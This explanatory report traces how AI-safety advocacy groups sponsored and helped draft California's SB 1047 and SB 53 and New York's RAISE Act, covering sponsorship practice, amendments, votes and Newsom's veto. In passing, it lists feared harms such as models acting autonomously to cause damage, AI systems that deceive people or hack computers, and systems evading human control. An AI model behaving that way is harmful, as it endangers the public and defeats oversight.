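# AI-safety advocacy groups as drafters and sponsors of frontier AI bills: SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

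## What does it mean to sponsor a state bill, and which groups sponsored these?

In 2024 and 2025, the legislatures of California and New York passed three bills on the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models and the companies that build them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a narrower successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. The bills focused on rare, very large disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and mostly left everyday harms, such as biased hiring software, to other laws.

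A few advocacy groups worked on these bills with the legislators who introduced them. Four of the groups formally sponsored one or both of the California bills: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and the Secure AI Project. Opponents accused such groups of writing into law a belief, held by few people, that AI would soon cause a catastrophe. The sponsors replied that they were asking for sensible precautions, many of which the companies had already promised to take. The strength of the opponents' charge depends partly on what a sponsor does, and the term has different meanings in California and New York.

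### Frontier models, training computation and timelines

All three bills single out *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Because "most capable" is hard to enforce as a legal test, the drafters turned to something developers can count, *training computation*. This is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which involves running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarises a version of the bill that set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. That version also introduced the term "computing cluster" for a bank of linked machines with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would take between 11 and 12 days to reach the threshold.

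A bill can also set its threshold in dollars. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes an early version of the bill that covered only developers that had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computation. The amount of computation and its cost are both proxies for capability. A better training method could make a smaller model equally capable, which is presumably why SB 1047 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as those above the threshold.

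*Timelines* are estimates of how soon AI will reach some level of capability, such as the ability to do most of the work that people do. Someone with short timelines expects this within a few years. A person can favour a law against a severe harm without a firm view on when that harm might come.

### Who proposes, who drafts and who decides in California

In California, the *sponsor* of a bill is the person or group that brought the legislator the idea for the bill or its wording (Micheli, 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*). The legislator whose name is on the bill is its *author*, whereas in Congress that member is called the sponsor. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines a sponsor as a legislator, private individual or group "who develops a measure and advocates its passage". Some legislative analyses list the sponsor under the heading "source",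 which means the same thing.

*Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature* (LeBov and Micheli, 2023) is the fullest account of what a sponsor does, written by practitioners for lobbyists whose clients want to sponsor a bill. LeBov and Micheli tell these lobbyists that the bill is "truly your responsibility". On their account, the sponsor first asks whether a lawsuit, a regulation or a negotiation would solve the problem better than a statute. If not, the sponsor researches the problem, writes a fact sheet, drafts language and consults committee staff and the governor's office. The sponsor then chooses a legislator to carry the bill, which LeBov and Micheli consider one of the hardest decisions because the first choice often declines. After the bill is introduced, the sponsor lines up supporters, negotiates with opponents, prepares witnesses who may get about two minutes each, and lobbies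 the governor's staff.

LeBov and Micheli warn that starting with a stronger bill than the sponsor expects to get, to leave room for concessions, can "paint a target on the bill" that later amendments do not remove. They advise the sponsor of a vetoed bill to study what went wrong, talk to the governor's staff and consider returning with different language, because controversial measures often take several years. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors returned the following year with SB 53.

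Any text a sponsor brings passes through the Office of Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's own lawyers, who draft all bills and amendments. The California State Senate calls amendments that someone else drafted "foreign amendments". Micheli points to this office in answer to critics who think that sponsors dictate the law, but Legislative Counsel checks a bill's form and its fit with existing law, not where the idea came from. Public broadcaster KQED's *Details Hidden on Legislative Lawyers Drafting Bills for Influential Groups* also found that these lawyers unofficially draft legislation for interest groups at taxpayers' expense. A bill in Legislative Counsel's wording may therefore have begun as an outside group's bill.

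The author's formal powers are a better safeguard. Only a legislator can introduce a bill, and that legislator, known as the author, can propose amendments, oppose those of other members and drop the bill. In SB 1047, for example, the definition of a covered model (one large enough to fall under the bill) included the words "in 2024", left over from earlier drafting. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, agreed to an amendment removing them. The sponsors could only request such a change.

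How far an author uses these powers varies from bill to bill. KQED reporters asked around the Capitol in 2015 for *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself* and found no agreed definition of a sponsor. The legislative director of the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association said that sponsorship "means we take ownership". A spokesman for the California Labor Federation described a smaller role, working closely with the author and campaigning for the bill. Senator Jerry Hill called a bill sponsored only if lobbyists controlled it from beginning to end, including which amendments to accept. By that definition, he did not count his own bill on property tax for aircraft as sponsored, although two people who had attended a meeting in his office said that the airlines had drafted language for it.

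Micheli's own two accounts differ on who does the work. In the guide for lobbyists, the sponsor does most of it, including the fact sheet and the negotiations. In his later article, which rebuts critics of sponsored bills, the bill author's staff write the talking points, recruit supporters and deal with the opposition. Both accounts are probably true of some bills, so one has to ask the people involved in a particular bill who did what.

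### What the committee analysis records

A bill does not name its sponsors, but the public can learn who they are from the analysis that committee staff write before a hearing. The analysis explains how the bill would change the law and often lists the groups for and against it. Staff get the sponsor information from the author's office. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *Background Information Request*, a form every author before that committee had to complete, first asks whether the bill has a sponsor and requests a contact. The committee would not schedule a hearing without the completed form, and it told authors that the analysis might quote their answers word for word. SB 53 passed this committee 13 to 0 in 2025.

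A committee can require a completed form but has little means of checking the answer. KQED reported that neither house had a rule requiring legislators to disclose a bill's sponsor or what the sponsor had done, "including writing every word of the proposed law in question". Lobbying reports listed the numbers of the bills a lobbyist worked on each quarter, but not the kind of work.

In April 2024, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as co-sponsors of SB 1047. They noted support from technology companies and labour organisations, and opposition from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations. A year later, the committee's analysis of SB 53 listed Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors and recorded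 no timely opposition. The analysis includes a statement by Wiener, which stressed California's leadership in AI and the retreat of the federal government. It also includes part of a letter from the sponsors and their allies, which began with employees who may be the first to learn of a danger and whose contracts may stop them from reporting it.

An entry naming a group as a bill's sponsor is good evidence that the group worked for the bill and that the legislator was willing to say so, but it is poor evidence of who wrote which clause. It doesn't establish that the group wrote the bill.

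### How common sponsored bills are

Outside sponsors are common in California. Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, used bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found that 40% of the bills legislators introduced, and more than 60% of those that became law, had an outside sponsor. Sponsored bills still did better when she matched them with unsponsored bills that were similar on several measures. Matching doesn't show that sponsorship caused the difference, because groups may choose bills that were already likely to pass or legislators who are good at passing them. Kroeger also found that legislators carry fewer sponsored bills as they gain experience, which fits the view that sponsors supply expertise that newer members lack.

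Counts of sponsored bills in California vary. According to California Healthline's *Lobbyists Sponsor Almost 40% of Bills in Calif. Legislature*, the *San Jose Mercury News* found that outside groups were behind more than 1,800 bills in the 2007–08 session, or 39%. About half of these became law, compared with about a fifth of the bills that lawmakers wrote alone. For 2013–14, KQED found a named sponsor on only 716 of 4,800 bills, or 15%. As of April 2015, 49 of the new session's 908 bills had one.

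The low later figures are best read as a count of admitted sponsors, since interest groups are unlikely to have lost interest in sponsoring bills. One legislator's chief of staff told KQED that the newspaper's 2010 coverage had taught the Capitol to stop identifying so many bills as sponsored. Earlier practice was more open, and the analysis of a bill from the 2001–02 session names the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds as its sponsor. KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* showed that, even counting only admitted sponsors, 116 of the 120 legislators carried at least one sponsored bill in 2013–14, and twenty carried ten or more.

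Given this background, SB 1047 and SB 53 were not unusual in having sponsors. Wiener's office named them, though KQED's reporting suggests no rule required it to. An objection to the bills has to rest on who these sponsors were and what they wanted.

### New York, and the three bills side by side

In New York, as in Congress, the sponsor of a bill is the legislator who introduces it. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in the Assembly, and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the matching bill in the Senate. Outside groups can bring New York legislators ideas, send draft language and lobby for a bill, just as in California, but they get no official title, and New York has no counterpart to the line in a California bill analysis that names outside sponsors. Whether and how much outside groups shaped the text therefore has to be determined from statements by the legislators and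 the groups, lobbying filings and press reports.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Scott Wiener (author) | Scott Wiener (author) | Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes (sponsors) |
| Outside sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Economic Security California Action; Encode Justice | Encode; Economic Security California Action; Secure AI Project | None: New York has no formal outside sponsor |
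| Introduced | February 2024 | January 2025 | March 5, 2025 (Assembly); March 27, 2025 (Senate) |
| Passed by the legislature | August 2024 | September 2025 | June 2025 |
| Governor's decision | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | Signed September 29, 2025 | Signed December 19, 2025, on condition of later changes |
| Status in October 2026 | Dead | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027, in amended form |

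Hochul's condition was a *chapter amendment*, a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill after the legislature agrees to pass specified changes later.

### The four California sponsors

**Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund.** Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco in 2022. It does technical research, runs a computing cluster for other safety researchers, and has offered an online course and a fellowship for philosophers. Of the four groups, it has the most explicit view of AI risk. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of professors signed it, as did the heads of leading AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. A longer paper from the same year, by Hendrycks,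 Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, describes the dangers that concern the group, including engineered pandemics, autonomous warfare, and AI systems that deceive people or hack into computers.

The Center's sister organisation, the Action Fund, sponsored SB 1047 rather than the Center itself because of American tax law. Donors to a charity under section 501(c)(3) can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but the charity may not support or oppose candidates for office, and lobbying may not make up a substantial part of its work. Because "substantial" is vague, many charities choose a fixed limit on lobbying expenses instead: 20% of the first $500,000 they spend on their charitable purposes in a year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year could put $250,000 of it into lobbying. A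 social-welfare group under section 501(c)(4) can lobby for its purposes without any such limit, but its donors get no deduction. A charity that expects to lobby heavily therefore often sets up a 501(c)(4) organisation with separate accounts. Such organisations are suited to sponsoring bills in Sacramento, which takes months of meetings and testimony.

**Economic Security California Action** is the California lobbying arm of the Economic Security Project, a national group founded in 2016 and best known for its campaigns for guaranteed income and against concentrated corporate power. It sponsored both California bills, for different reasons than the Center for AI Safety. Both bills included a plan for CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud-computing cluster that would give researchers outside the big companies the machines they need. In *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government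 Action to Make AI Safe* (2025), the group's director, Teri Olle, opens her statement with the hope that AI will benefit everyone, "not just a handful of tech corporations and their investors". She calls the safety rules common sense but spends more words on CalCompute, so the group does not seem to be acting out of fear of imminent catastrophe.

**Encode** sponsored both California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. Sneha Revanur started it as Encode Justice in 2020, while she was still at school, to fight a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with software that scores defendants for risk. The group drew in students and young people and took on other unfair or intrusive algorithms before it turned to frontier models. It later changed its name to Encode, or Encode AI.

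Encode's public case for SB 53 is moderate in tone. In a press release from Encode AI (2025), Revanur said that the bill reflected "a common-sense consensus on AI development", and the group stressed that the bill wrote into law promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. Two prominent supporters used much graver language in the same release. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of deep learning, said that the risks of AI "could threaten us all", and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, wrote of potentially irreversible harms. Encode also claimed a leading role in opposing a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years. By its own count, it organised five open letters in about six weeks on behalf of more than 150 organisations and 850 concerned parents.

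**Secure AI Project.** The Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53 but not SB 1047. Its co-founder and senior policy adviser is Woodside, who had earlier written the paper on catastrophic risks with Hendrycks. In Encode's release, he defended SB 53 on narrow grounds, as a way to give the public "visibility into how AI developers are keeping their AI systems secure". Economic Security California Action mistakenly calls the group the "Safe AI Project" in one place.

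The Secure AI Project replaced the Action Fund as a sponsor of SB 53, but two people who had worked for the Action Fund or its sister organisation promoted the bill from other groups. Woodside came from the Center for AI Safety's research side. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who had argued for SB 1047 as senior policy counsel at the Action Fund, was by July 2025 vice president of state affairs and general counsel at Encode AI, where he spoke for the new bill. The sponsor lists alone would therefore give the misleading impression that the group most closely tied to warnings of extinction had left the field after the veto.

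## Who wrote SB 1047?

### The salons and the 2023 outline

Senator Wiener says SB 1047 came out of conversations with people in San Francisco's AI industry. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), a podcast interview about his AI bills, he says people he trusted, including AI company employees and startup founders, asked him to talk with them about AI safety. He went to "a series of dinners and salons", where guests described what they were building and worried that only non-binding pledges kept the companies careful. They wanted to explore a law.

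The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the bill and wrote its history on Astral Codex Ten, gives more detail about some of the guests. He quotes the *New York Times* on salons of "young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers". He also says that someone once asked a former girlfriend of his to explain AI risk to a state senator, and that she heard months later that the senator had taken it to heart. The anecdote is second-hand, but it fits the opponents' view that Wiener learned about AI from a circle of people already worried about catastrophe.

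In September 2023 Wiener published an outline, SB 294. It was an *intent bill*, which states what the Legislature means to do and cannot itself become a working law. TIME reported that it was less than three pages long. It proposed that developers of the largest models disclose how they test for dangers and what they would do if they found any. Developers would be liable for failing to take precautions, and cloud-computing companies would have to check the identity of customers who buy enough computation to train such a model. Wiener left the computing threshold blank. He told TIME that lawmakers still had to decide whether companies or individual employees would be liable, and that Newsom would ultimately choose the agency to enforce the rules.

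The press release for the outline, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023), names one organisation that Wiener's office consulted, the Alignment Research Center. This nonprofit studies how to keep advanced AI under human control. Its founder, Paul Christiano, said in the release that companies could remove most of the risk by watching for early signs of dangerous capabilities and having a plan to respond. An AI-safety group was therefore involved from the beginning, though it never became a sponsor.

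Wiener says he texted a link to the outline to venture capitalists and senior technology executives, including some he expected to dislike it, and got almost no response.

### How the sponsors came in

Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in August 2024 that Wiener published the outline and then looked for organisations to help turn it into detailed legislation. Wiener approached the Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Calvin said these groups "really worked on putting additional technical meat on the bones".

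The Action Fund exists partly because of Wiener. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast debate from May 2024, Calvin said that the Center for AI Safety was getting many inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener, and wanted a separate body that could do more direct policy work than a charity can. The exact order of events is less clear. Calvin later told the online publication Pirate Wires that the Center created the fund after Wiener had "approached us about being a co-sponsor". Pirate Wires then amended its article to say that Wiener first contacted the Center, which set up the fund, and that he approached the fund about sponsorship afterwards. In both versions, Wiener contacted the Center before the fund existed. That doesn't settle who wrote the text, but it counts against the idea that a lobby brought a finished bill to Sacramento and looked for a legislator to introduce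 it.

Before introducing the bill, Wiener sent a draft to several people who later opposed it, whom he hasn't named. He says some did not respond and others thought the draft reasonable. He introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and the press release named all three sponsors. He says hardly anyone argued about the bill for about three months after that.

### Where CalCompute came from

Alexander, relying on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, credits Economic Security California Action's parent network with the idea for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. He wrote that "apparently someone made some kind of deal" and that the group's wish list went into the same bill as the safety rules.

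The dates make this account of the idea's origin doubtful. The 2023 outline already included CalCompute by name, and Wiener's office described it as building on Stanford's proposal for a National Research Cloud. If Calvin is right that Wiener recruited the sponsors after publishing the outline, none of them brought CalCompute to him as a sponsor. Economic Security California Action could have spoken to Wiener earlier, but there is no public record of it.

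The group became CalCompute's main champion. In the press release for the bill, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the group's director, Teri Olle, complained that a handful of companies dominated the AI market and praised CalCompute as a way to open it up. She did not mention catastrophic risk. A likelier explanation than Alexander's is that CalCompute drew the group to the bill.

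### The text of March 2024

Most state AI bills of the time dealt with what AI systems produce, such as misinformation or discriminatory decisions. SB 1047 instead regulated how companies develop models, with duties that began before training (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The March 20, 2024 version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed for its first hearing, best shows the original design.

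The bill applied to models above the 10^26 threshold and to any likely to match them on common benchmarks. The developer of such a model had to consider whether it might have a *hazardous capability*. This meant that someone could use the model to cause one of the following harms, and that the harm would be significantly harder to cause without such a model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
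- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own, in ways that would be criminal if a person did them;
- other threats of comparable severity.

The definition included capabilities that would appear only after outside experts had modified the model.

Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could make a *positive safety determination*. This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, with a margin for error and for later modifications. A developer that made the determination had to certify it to the state under penalty of perjury, and was exempt from most of the other duties. Few frontier developers could have made it with confidence, since they were predicting the abilities of a model that did not yet exist.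 The exemption would mainly have helped developers building models no more capable than ones others had already tested.

Developers that could not make the determination had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol describing their tests. They also had to follow "covered guidance", which included federal standards, the state's own guidance and industry best practice. They could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. They had to test the finished model, and if it did not pass, they had to add safeguards before release and ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that its actions could be traced back to it. They could not release it while an unreasonable risk remained. A senior executive had to certify compliance every year, and the company had to report safety incidents within 72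 hours.

A new Frontier Model Division inside the California Department of Technology would review the certificates, issue guidance, accredit outside auditors and advise the attorney general. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model and keep records for seven years. They would also have to be able to cut off the computation in an emergency.

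Only the attorney general could enforce these duties in court. The maximum civil penalty was 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for a later one. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the model shut down or deleted, but only after actual harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety.

### Who held the pen

Calvin describes the sponsors' part as "technical advising". On the *Emergency Pod* he said that Wiener and his legislative director were closely involved and made the final call on what went into the bill. Pirate Wires quotes a tidied version of this remark that omits what seems to be a mention of amendments to the bill's language, though the podcast's machine-made transcript is garbled at that point. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that some legislators defer heavily to staff and outside groups, but that Wiener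 was "very deeply in the details". Calvin worked for a sponsor and had reason to play down its influence, especially while opponents were attacking it.

Wiener gives the sponsors even less credit. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (May 20, 2024), he wrote that "my team and I designed SB 1047's framework". He listed three ideas he had personally rejected: automatic liability for any damage a model caused, a state licence for releasing a model, and a right for members of the public to sue. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that many people in the AI safety community wanted measures of this kind, including licensing. Their absence from the bill suggests that somebody held back the more ambitious proposals. That could have been Wiener, as he says, or the sponsors, who may have judged that the Legislature would never pass them.

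The opposing account appeared in Pirate Wires in July 2024. *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024) reported that the Action Fund "in all but name" wrote the bill. The article was mainly about a possible conflict of interest, since Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had co-founded an AI safety company. As evidence of authorship, it cited Calvin's podcast remarks, a detailed thread in which Hendrycks explained and defended the bill soon after its introduction, and Hendrycks's testimony to a legislative committee on July 2. This evidence shows that Hendrycks knew the bill well and campaigned for it, but the same could be true of a sponsor that had reviewed someone else's draft. The summary above the article makes the weaker claim that the Center's lobbying arm "helped draft" the bill.

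Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had debated Calvin on the *Emergency Pod*, made the strongest claim. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* (2024), he called Hendrycks the bill's "intellectual driving force" and wrote that Hendrycks and the Center had drafted it in all but name. He cited Calvin's remark about policymakers' inquiries and the Pirate Wires article, which itself rested largely on Calvin's podcast appearance, but produced no draft, email or witness. The two articles therefore amount to one piece of evidence, the account of Calvin, a sponsor's employee, who said that the senator made the decisions.

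Ball's explanation of why Wiener listened to these groups is stronger than his claim about who wrote the bill. He argued that when legislators rushed to respond to ChatGPT, nearly all the organisations working on AI policy came out of effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers to where its members think they will do the most good. Lawmakers turned to these organisations, he said, because nobody else showed up. Wiener's own account of the outline that investors ignored supports this. Ball also pointed to older ties between Wiener and effective altruists, who had campaigned on the same side on housing policy. Those ties might explain why Wiener trusted the groups, but they are not evidence of how the AI bill was drafted.

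The text of SB 1047 offers some evidence, which neither side made much of, that parts of it were copied from federal policy. Wiener told KQED, for *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*, that his bill drew heavily on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which came out between the outline and the bill. The order used the same threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers must report to the federal government, and it defined large computing clusters in almost the same words. Calvin also took the bill's main categories of danger (weapons, cyberattacks, and systems that evade human control) from the order.

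Ball would answer that the same school of thought influenced the order, and he did describe its computing thresholds that way. But he also mentions that the Center for AI Safety had proposed strict rules in early 2024 for models trained with more than 10^23 operations. SB 1047's threshold was a thousand times higher, so if the Center wrote the bill alone, it made the bill much milder than its own proposal.

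Supporters of the bill also disagree about who wrote it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, described it in *In Support of SB 1047* as written by Wiener and then revised in consultation with nearly every faction of the AI community. Alexander, who also supported the bill, thought it "owes much of its specifics" to the three sponsors. Alexander's view fits the record better. The outline had no threshold, penalties or named agency, and five months later the bill had all three. Calvin says the sponsors worked on that stage of the drafting.

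There is therefore good evidence that the sponsors helped draft SB 1047, and they probably supplied much of its technical detail. The claim that the Action Fund wrote it is an inference from that help, and there is no additional evidence that Hendrycks personally did. No public document shows who among the sponsors or Wiener's staff wrote the positive safety determination or the other clauses that caused most of the trouble.

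### What the amendments removed, and for whom

Critics began attacking the bill on X in the spring. Many were open-source developers, who publish their models for others to download and modify. They feared that they would be unable to meet a duty to shut down copies already on other people's computers. Wiener replied in his open letter that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. He also said that, after meeting open-source developers, founders and academics, he was considering changes to the definitions of covered models and their derivatives.

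Wiener later named open source and the shutdown requirement as the two main subjects of the amendments that followed. By June the definition of a full shutdown covered only models and copies that the developer itself controlled. To address the fear that the rules would catch startups as computation became cheaper, the amended bill required that a covered model cost more than $100 million to train, at average cloud prices, as well as exceed 10^26 operations. The amendments also removed the clause about models of similar performance. Anyone who *fine-tuned* a covered model, that is, trained it further on new data, would count as the developer of a new covered model only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

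Some changes made the bill stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which heard it on June 18, proposed deleting the exemption for models that developers could certify as safe in advance, by then called the "limited duty exemption". Every developer of a covered model would then have to test it. The committee also proposed mandatory outside audits from 2028, a five-member Board of Frontier Models to oversee the new division, and a power for the division to adjust the computing threshold from 2027. Only the Legislature would be able to change the $100 million floor. The committee's staff, who called the requirements "not onerous", were by this point redesigning parts of the sponsors' text.

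The most influential outside editor in the last round was Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Lovely (2024) reported in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that Anthropic sent a letter offering support if Wiener amended the bill. Its main request was to drop "broad pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state act against a company for poor precautions before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic preferred to let each developer write its own safety plan and to make it share liability for a catastrophe if the plan's shortcomings had contributed to it. Wiener told Lovely that he was positive about most of the proposals but reluctant to give up enforcement before harm. Calvin stressed that Anthropic had been neutral until then, though some readers had taken the letter as opposition.

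Anthropic also doubted that California could build a competent new regulator. Calvin thought this was a fair point, and said the state's budget deficit gave the appropriations committee a separate reason to avoid the cost. The mid-August amendments dropped the planned Frontier Model Division but kept a board. Fortune (2024) reported that they also replaced the criminal penalty for lying to the state with a civil one. Opponents had claimed that founders could go to prison for paperwork mistakes. Calvin called that claim wild because perjury requires a deliberate lie, but the change left opponents without the argument. The drafters also softened developers' general duty from giving "reasonable assurance" against critical harm to taking "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law.

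Anthropic got much of what it wanted on enforcement. By late August, the bill allowed the attorney general to hold a developer liable and fine it if it broke the rules and its model then caused, or helped someone cause, a critical harm, according to a summary by 80,000 Hours. Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but it still worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting demands.

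| | Outline, September 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024, with committee amendments | Final, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Threshold left blank | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
| Fine-tuned models | Not specified | No separate threshold | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations | Covered above $10 million of fine-tuning |
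| Exemption for models certified safe in advance | Not specified | Yes | No | No |
| Oversight | An unnamed reviewing body | Frontier Model Division | Division under a five-member board | Nine-member board in an existing agency, no division |
| Outside audits | By the reviewing body, as needed | Where appropriate | Every developer, from 2028 | Every developer, yearly from 2026 |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

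Wiener agreed to drop the regulator, the criminal penalty and much of the early enforcement because a company, a budget committee or hostile critics objected to them. The sponsors kept supporting the bill throughout. At least four groups edited the bill that reached the governor: Wiener's office, the sponsors, the Assembly's committees and Anthropic.

### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on May 21, 2024, before most of the public fight. The Assembly passed an amended version on August 28, and the Senate approved the changes the next day. Wiener's office reported the votes as 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Later tallies give 48 to 16 and 30 to 9, probably because members changed or added votes after the first count. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one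 vote to nine even though the bill had become weaker. Calvin noticed that opponents outside the Capitol also seemed to get louder with each concession. He suspected that many of them cared less about the details of SB 1047 than about stopping any law that regulated the models themselves.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, giving reasons that did not concern who had written it. He accepted the need for safety protocols but objected that SB 1047 covered models based on their size and cost. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed.

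Alexander thought the argument about small models was insincere because opponents had spent months demanding guarantees that the rules would spare smaller developers. He described the politics fairly, but Newsom did identify a weakness in relying on size. A cost threshold is a rough guide to danger, and the June amendments had made it rougher by deleting the clause on models of similar performance. Removing the threshold altogether would have exposed the startups and academics whom the same amendments were meant to protect. Alexander raised a different problem with the demand to look at how companies use a model. A terrorist who fine-tunes a published model to build a weapon will not comply with a rule about applications, so the state can usefully regulate only the company that trained the original.

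Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. In a joint statement the same day, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the three sponsors promised to keep working on AI safety legislation. The Legislature did not override the veto by the November 30 deadline.

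## Was the danger SB 1047 addressed a fringe belief?

Many people who wanted Newsom to veto SB 1047 called the danger imaginary, though he did not when he vetoed it. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thanked him for rejecting "safetyism, doomerism, and decline", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). A "doomer" here is someone who expects AI to destroy humanity, and opponents who used the word were making several independent complaints. Trade groups said that the harms the bill targeted were science fiction. Some writers and researchers said that only a small movement, or a few naive people, believed in them. Democrats in Congress complained that the bill did not address the harms AI was already causing.

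### The science-fiction charge

The trade group Chamber of Progress dismissed the danger early, in *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024), a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee dated March 11. Its policy director, Todd O'Boyle, wrote that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction" about "imagined threats of machines run amok", and that these scenarios had "no basis in reality".

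O'Boyle's practical complaint, that nobody could make a positive safety determination about a model that did not yet exist, was better than his rhetoric. He expected the threat of a lawsuit to make developers play ever more fanciful games of "what if", and he wanted the law to target people who misuse AI instead. The Assembly removed the pre-training determination in the summer, but he still said in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* that the bill had "more in common with Blade Runner or The Terminator than the real world".

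That week eight groups, among them Chamber of Progress, the trade association NetChoice and the free-market R Street Institute, called the harms "entirely theoretical" in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). Their reason, which was true, was that nobody had ever misused a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to cause mass casualties. They also cited research which concluded that large language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, and so pose no existential threat to humanity. This research is weak evidence against SB 1047, because most of the harms on the bill's list involved a person misusing a model, and a model that never learns anything by itself can still help someone build a weapon.

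In a statement that the California Senate Judiciary Committee printed, Wiener said that testing had found no hazardous capabilities in existing models, only warning signs that much larger ones might have them, so he had set the threshold above the size of any model yet trained. The two sides agreed that the harms had not happened, but disagreed about how much evidence a legislature needs before it acts. The committee's staff quoted the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which warned that waiting for concrete harms would almost certainly mean regulating too late. This argument is strong where the first instance of a harm could kill thousands of people. On its own, though, it would justify a law against any imaginable disaster, so the bill's supporters also needed evidence about these particular disasters.

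Wiener set out his evidence in August, after Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to him opposing the bill. *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024) cited a Bloomberg report in which an expert who had tested a model intensively said that such tools had gone from useless to "quite good" in a year. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected AI models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. OpenAI and Anthropic had both listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the threats their models might pose, and the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended testing for them.

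Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice went further in *Setting the Record Straight*, telling Lofgren and her colleagues that AI systems had already given practical help with acquiring biological weapons, and that researchers had turned GPT-4 into a system with basic web-hacking skills. These claims and Wiener's statement that no model yet had a hazardous capability can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because the bill counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without the model. A model could give an attacker some help without meeting that definition.

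The supporters' evidence in 2024 consisted of expert judgement and early test results. Nobody had shown that a model made a mass-casualty attack significantly easier. But O'Boyle had claimed that the threats had no basis in reality, and the companies' own testing programmes are enough to refute that.

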